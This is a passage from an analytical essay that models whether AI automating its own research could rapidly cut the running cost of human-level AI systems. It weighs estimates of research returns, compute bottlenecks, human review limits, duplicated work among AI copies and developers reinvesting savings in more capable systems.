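Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, and nearly all the ranges run from below 1 to above it, so choices about measurement can decide whether the loop appears to accelerate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that earlier estimates of r for AI use the computation needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computation needed to run one. Nobody knows whether research improves the two at similar rates. Chan and colleagues also share Eth and Davidson's concern that growing computing power may have made the estimates of r too high.

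The estimate of r depends just as much on how research effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers in each field, while Tadepalli used staff numbers at leading companies. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI industry have grown only about 23% a year, and dividing Tadepalli's efficiency rate by that figure would put r above 4. This might be the better comparison if most savings came from ideas the whole industry shared. Counting experiment compute as part of research effort would instead bring r down to 0.8.

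*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines r differently, as the power to which efficiency is raised in the equation for its rate of growth. The threshold for acceleration is still 1, but if researchers never duplicate work, an r of 2 in the sense used here would be 1.5 in Ord's.

### How each model starts the loop

The value of r describes what happens once AI does most of the research. The time to close a gap also depends on how much research AI can do at the start, which the published models treat very differently.

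Chan and colleagues assume that human-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives a workforce of 20 million, though this could be about ten times too high or too low.

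At $10 million per instance, the roughly $20 billion that OpenAI may spend on inference in 2026 would pay for a workforce of 2,000, which is one ten-thousandth of 20 million. OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to run them all.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how fast the loop would run if AI did all the research. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, as in recent estimates for training. They average Epoch AI's results to get an r of about 1.4, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. By the same arithmetic, the gap of 10 would close in about 11 months and the gap of 100 in about 16.

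This may be somewhat too fast. Their averages imply that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster, whereas Tadepalli and Ord assume that the pace would at most double. Making that change and keeping the same r adds two or three months to the time needed to close the 100-fold gap. A bigger problem for an expensive system is that AI alone has to match the current pace of research from the first day. For a developer with 1,000 human researchers, that would take 1,000 instances and $10 billion a year.

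Eth and Davidson also begin with AI that has automated all AI research. They expect millions of copies, enough to make efficiency double every one or two months instead of about every six. But they also consider a case where each copy initially has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought, so 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. They expect efficiency gains to reduce this thinking time soon afterwards, but don't work out how long that would take.

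Davidson and Houlden also start from full automation, though Ord notes that their approach can include a mix of people and AI, with the AI share rising as efficiency improves. Tadepalli's model includes human researchers throughout, but its two conditions describe long-run growth and don't show how long the early stages last. Ho and Whitfill estimate only r, so their results don't depend on how the loop starts.

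### Why a costly first system starts slowly

Suppose a developer has 1,000 human researchers and spends $1 billion a year on computing for AI researchers. At $10 million a year each, it can run 100 instances, which add 10% to the workforce. That number is generous, because in the earlier illustration of how the value of instances falls, even a developer with a $50 billion computing bill should run only 50.

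If the people alone would halve the cost of an instance in seven months, adding the instances would shorten that to about six and a half months. People would do ten-elevenths of the work in this first round. They would also have cheaper models such as Sol to tune kernels, so the expensive instances might find less than the remaining eleventh of the savings.

| Yearly cost of one instance | Instances for $1 billion | AI's share of research labour |
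|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 | 9% |
| $5 million | 200 | 17% |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 50% |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

For any developer that spends as much on AI researchers as on human ones, AI does half of the research only once an instance costs as much as a human researcher. By then the tenfold cost gap has closed, so people do most of the work of closing it. AI can do most of the work only after that, as the cost of an instance falls from a researcher's to an office worker's.

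A small AI share also weakens the loop. A 1% gain in efficiency lets the developer run 1% more instances, but if AI does 9% of the research, the whole workforce grows by only 0.09%. With a fixed human staff and fixed chips, progress accelerates only if

AI's share of research labour × r > 1

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) derives a general version of this rule, in which the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If AI does 9% of the research, r would have to be above 11 for progress to speed up. If r is 2, progress slows until AI does half of the research, then speeds up. If r is 1.07, progress doesn't speed up until AI does 93% of the research, which happens when an instance costs about $70,000. Both gaps have closed by then, so the loop would not have accelerated at any point before they closed.

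To turn this into years, we also need to know how much research the developer's staff have already done. If their number grew 2.36-fold a year to reach 1,000, their past work adds up to about 1,160 researcher-years. Assume too that people and instances are equally productive and that nobody duplicates work. The gaps then close after the following number of years:

| Research workforce | Gap of 10, r = 1.07 | Gap of 100, r = 1.07 | Gap of 10, r = 2 | Gap of 100, r = 2 |
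|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, no instances | 8.8 | 85 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 people and $1 billion a year of instances | 5.9 | 21 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 people and $10 billion a year of instances | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff growing 2.36-fold a year, no instances | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Growing staff and $1 billion a year of instances | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

With a fixed staff and r = 1.07, the loop cuts the time to close the 100-fold gap from 85 years to 21, which is still far slower than the recent trend. If the staff keep growing at the recent rate, the trend continues without the instances, and spending $1 billion a year on them closes the gap less than two months sooner, or about six months sooner at r = 2. That staff growth is hard to sustain, however, since the developer would have about 74,000 researchers after five years. The expensive system would probably be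 most useful once hiring slowed.

A larger initial budget changes the result more than anything else in the table. With $10 billion a year, the instances double the research workforce immediately. The 100-fold gap then closes without any hiring, in 3.6 years at r = 1.07 and in under 10 months at r = 2. This assumes that 1,000 additional researchers could all do useful work, which is doubtful if the best ideas run out quickly or the instances have to share chips for experiments.

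Measurements of current AI also suggest that the loop is still fairly weak. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain has been about 9% per point, according to a rough estimate based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. The figure has been rising. These numbers cover AI progress in general, including new abilities, so they don't measure how fast running costs would fall.

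Each round of the loop also takes time, because a developer has to test a saving and put it into use before the additional instances can start work. Ord shows that efficiency can't grow towards infinity in a finite time, as it does in the simplest models with r above 1, unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. A hundredfold gap could close without the rounds getting any shorter. If each round took three months and halved the cost, seven rounds would close the gap in 21 months. Finishing sooner would require larger savings per round or shorter rounds.

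## Checking what could slow the cost reduction or use up the savings

The estimates of how soon the gaps would close assume that every additional AI researcher has chips for its experiments, never waits for people, and works on something new. They also assume that the developer spends each saving on running more of the same AI researchers. If any of these assumptions is wrong, running costs may fall more slowly, or may fall while spending on AI keeps rising.

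### Experiments that need the same chips

In the earlier example, an AI researcher used $10 million of inference and $35 million of experiments a year, so a budget of $4.5 billion would pay for 100 researchers. If inference became ten times cheaper, the same budget would pay for 125, and if it became 100 times cheaper, 128. Cheaper inference would therefore enlarge the workforce by less than 30%, unless the researchers could manage with fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

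Whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose computation becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers. If companies then use over 1% more computation per researcher, the elasticity is above 1 and the two are good substitutes. If the increase is less than 1%, the elasticity is below 1. At 0, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones.

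Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the speed of research when the number of chips is fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling with a standard economic formula, giving labour and computation equal weight. The same formula shows what happens with smaller increases in labour:

| Research labour, compared with today | Speed of progress at elasticity 0.5 | At 0.71 | At 0.83 | At 1 |
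|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.05 times | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

An elasticity of 0.71 is close to the US manufacturing figure used in Erdil and Barnett's argument about experiments. Adding a hundred expensive instances to a staff of 1,000, a 10% increase, speeds up research by about 5% in every column. The elasticity starts to matter only when instances are cheap enough to run in their thousands. Even then, the ceiling limits the speed of research, not the total saving. At 5.7 times the current pace, a 100-fold fall in cost would take about eight months instead of 3.9 years, assuming savings don't become harder to find.

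In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity for AI research from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and computation between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and the price of computation from GPU rental rates. They had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

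The estimated elasticity of substitution between computation and researchers depends on how computation is measured. Counting raw computation gives 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. Counting experiments near the size of the company's largest models gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If the true value is 0, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

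The same spending can give opposite answers, as a simplified example shows. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper, the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it, and wages stay the same. The company doubles its research staff and spends ten times as much on computation.

- **Counting computation:** The company has 100 times as much as before, or 50 times as much per researcher. A 50-fold increase after a tenfold fall in price suggests easy substitution, with an elasticity of 1.7.
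- **Counting large experiments:** Each one now costs ten times as much, so the company can afford the same number as before, or half as many per researcher. Halving the number after a tenfold rise in price suggests that researchers can't easily replace experiments. The elasticity is 0.3.

Both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates are uncertain. The first stayed above 2 when they left out 2024 or used only DeepMind's data, but it fell to 1.49 for the years since 2020 and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computation differently. They also fixed the ratio of research to training computation, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

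The second estimate is also less worrying for running costs than for AI progress in general. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient software doesn't by itself allow more frontier-sized experiments, because training runs benefit from it in the same proportion as research. This matters if the frontier keeps moving, but a developer that wants the same human-level system for less money has a fixed target, so each efficiency gain makes the next full-sized test cheaper. The main difficulty is that the developer may want most of its chips for a larger successor.

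Forethought replies that researchers can get more out of smaller and better-chosen experiments. It also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must have fallen, yet software progress didn't slow. Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which would allow research to go at least 30 times faster.

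However, small experiments may miss the most valuable ideas. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes research that found the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computation to find and confirm. This fits the evidence that past gains in training efficiency depended on scale.

Current agents are also poor at choosing experiments. *MLS-Bench* (2026) normally gives agents three full training runs of a small language model on each pre-training task. In one test, agents could instead divide the computation for two of those runs among experiments of any size. Of the five agents, only GPT-5.4 improved its result, and it used little of the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of it and did worse. By contrast, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that coding agents scored higher when they used more of their computing budget, with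 a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs of fixed agent-model pairs. This doesn't show that a bigger budget helps, since an agent may continue when its search is going well.

Work on inference probably needs less experiment compute than most AI research, since an agent can test a kernel or a batching rule on a few chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check. They give inference optimisation as an example and contrast it with new model designs. But most of a tenfold cut in running cost would have to come from smaller or differently designed models, which a developer has to train before judging them.

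Better evidence will probably have to come from experiments on research itself. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computation. If the elasticity is 1, a fixed stock of chips would cut r, the returns to research effort, to a third of its estimated value, which would lower their figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. They propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much software progress each group makes. They also want to test how well findings from small models hold for large ones, although only a few companies could afford to do this at full scale.

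Agents could make such studies cheaper. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research, everything an agent runs draws on a budget that testers can change without changing the task. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an even cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. If experiments limit progress, managers should report a growing queue of untested ideas and expect extra chips to help much more than extra AI researchers.

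### Work that stays with people

If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the gain:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left to people + share done by AI ÷ AI's speed-up)

Suppose people keep a tenth of the work. If AI does the other nine-tenths ten times faster, the work as a whole gets done 5.3 times faster. If AI is 100 times faster, the overall speedup is 9.2 times, and no AI could raise it above 10. For example, a research leader might spend four hours of a 40-hour week choosing what to work on. If everything else took no time, the leader could direct ten times as many projects, and the decisions would then fill the week.

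A human-level system could, by definition, also do that tenth. A developer may still leave the work to people because it doesn't yet trust the system's judgement, or because its safety rules require a person's approval. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into engineering tasks, such as writing code and fixing bugs, and scientific tasks, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting surprising results and deciding which projects get chips. In mid-2025, AI helped most with engineering.

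Checking results can limit progress even more than choosing directions. Claude's attack on the simplified AES cipher took about a week to develop and nearly a month to check. If Claude had developed the attack instantly, the total time would have fallen from about five weeks to four, a speed-up of only about 1.25 times.

The human share of the work appears to be falling quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI didn't speed up the other 74% at all, the overall speed-up could not exceed 1.35 times. The true limit is higher, because AI also helps with work that people supervise closely. But people still step in often on OpenAI's longer tasks, so a human share of a tenth is not yet realistic for whole projects.

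The tenfold limit assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's model lets the proportions vary and lets people move to the tasks that AI can't do. With a tenth of tasks left to people and unlimited AI labour, output could then rise about 366-fold on Tadepalli's central assumption, compared with tenfold under fixed proportions.

In either version of the model, the tenth of tasks that need humans doesn't hold research back until AI supplies nine times as much labour as people, because until then the developer can move enough people to those tasks to keep up. A developer with 1,000 researchers and $1 billion a year for instances reaches this point when an instance costs about $111,000 a year. By then, the gap of 10 has closed and the gap of 100 nearly has.

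This result depends on people being able to change jobs. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 researchers are good at choosing directions, and those 100 are already fully occupied. If every project needs a fixed amount of their time, adding AI researchers would produce no extra output until AI took over some of their decisions. Developers probably fall between these two cases, since many engineers could learn to review results but fewer could lead a research programme.

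The limit also differs between kinds of work. In Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back overall progress. All three are favourable for efficiency work when a program can score the result, as it can for most kernels, but developing a new training method needs more human judgement.

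A developer can detect this limit by counting the hours people spend on each cost-saving change it adopts. If the hours per change stay the same while instances multiply, finished work will pile up waiting for review. If they fall as quickly as the number of instances grows, people are not the limit.

### Copies that repeat one another's work

Copies of a single model are at particular risk of duplicating research, because they have the same parameters and may try the same ideas when given the same problem. This may be why Anthropic's alignment agents made much less progress without assigned starting points. An agent can also repeat its own work. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test on real AI research problems, agents' results usually stopped improving after about nine hours, and the agents then used much of their computation on retries, debugging and experiments similar to earlier ones.

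In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers the similarity of today's AI copies a severe limitation, one that would remain even if every copy were as clever as Einstein. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

Economic models usually represent duplication by making the speed of progress proportional to

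(research effort)^λ

Doubling the number of researchers makes research twice as fast if λ = 1, but only 1.41 times as fast if λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.5, adding 100 AI instances to 1,000 people would speed up research by 4.9% instead of 10%, and adding 10,000 would make it 3.3 times as fast instead of 11 times.

The published models differ on the size of this discount. Tadepalli's equation allows any λ up to 1, but Tadepalli gives no separate value for it because the data determine only r, which combines λ with other quantities. Chan and colleagues use an average of 1.40, which is not a discount because it is above 1.

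Estimates of r already reflect some duplication, because they come from groups of people who sometimes repeated one another's work. They are too high for AI only if copies repeat one another's work more than people do. But even with the right r, a sudden increase in the workforce speeds up research less than the earlier calculations assumed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the workforce overnight with $10 billion of instances would make research only 1.41 times as fast.

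A constant λ still implies that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone likes. Trammell objects that some steps must happen in sequence. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and adding instances can't cut such a run to a week. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a developer can use at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work, such as software that coordinates teams of agents, raise this limit. If the tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve more slowly still, automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

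AI researchers are likely to coordinate better than people eventually. A new copy can start with everything an earlier copy had in its working context, and can read every experiment log. The developer can also give copies different starting points or train them to approach problems differently. Some duplication is also worth paying for. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study of US Air Force research, Nelson (1959) argued that parallel projects may be the most efficient approach in the early, cheap stages of development. It may therefore make sense to pay for ten instances to test rival ideas on small models, but probably not for ten full-sized training runs in parallel.

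Trammell proposes a direct test in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the nanoGPT problem for a fixed period, to see when adding more agents stops helping. A developer could look for the same effect in its own records. If the share of near-identical experiments rises with the number of instances while the number of distinct savings stays flat, the copies are repeating one another's work.

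A developer with only a handful of expensive instances can assign each a different problem by hand. Duplicated work, like the shortage of experiments, would mainly slow the later fall in the AI's running cost, from what a researcher costs towards what an office worker costs.

### Savings spent on a better system

A developer that makes its AI cheaper to run can keep the saving or spend it on longer reasoning, more attempts or a larger model. OpenAI seems to have done much more of the second. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research computation used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Even if the cost of each token had halved over that time, the increase in use would have far outweighed the saving.

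Suppose software makes the original $10 million system 3.22 times cheaper to run each year, the rate that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated. Each year the developer also builds a better system that costs 20% more to run than the previous one did when it was new. The developer has 1,000 human researchers and always runs 100 instances of its newest system:

| Years after the first system | Cost of the original system's yearly work | Yearly cost of one instance of the newest system | Spending on instances per human researcher |
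|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 1 | $3.1 million | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| 2 | $960,000 | $14.4 million | $1.4 million |
| 3 | $300,000 | $17.3 million | $1.7 million |
| 4 | $93,000 | $20.7 million | $2.1 million |

After four years, the original system's work costs less than employing an office worker, although the developer's spending per researcher has doubled. Someone who looked only at the newest system would conclude that human-level AI was becoming more expensive. But the newest system may do the work of many researchers, so its $20.7 million cost doesn't mean it is 20.7 times as expensive as a human researcher for the same work.

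This pattern is consistent with the argument about running cost, but it could slow the cost reduction. If the developer uses half of each efficiency gain for longer reasoning or for training a successor, a 1% gain adds only 0.5% more instances. This halves the feedback from savings to the AI workforce, so AI's share of research labour multiplied by r would have to exceed 2, instead of 1, before progress accelerated.

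Developers may put even more of their efficiency gains into more capable models if their supply of chips grows more slowly. In the model used by *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of a developer's compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks its AI models can complete. That slowdown would give the developer a strong reason to use its efficiency gains this way.

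Spending on capability can also lower costs, since a better model may need fewer attempts. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 doubled Opus 4.8's score on the Frontier-Bench test at a lower cost per task. The newest system therefore isn't always the most expensive, and training a new model is sometimes the fastest way to make abilities that earlier models already had affordable.

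Anyone who says that the gap has closed should therefore specify the work and the quality they mean. A good test would measure, every few months, the lowest total cost of completing a fixed set of research and office tasks to the same standard, including failed attempts and human checking. If that cost falls while spending per researcher rises, the developer is spending its savings on capability, but the gap is still closing. Even well after solving the technical problem, a developer could keep the cheaper system from ordinary employers by withdrawing its older models or using all its chips for the newest one.
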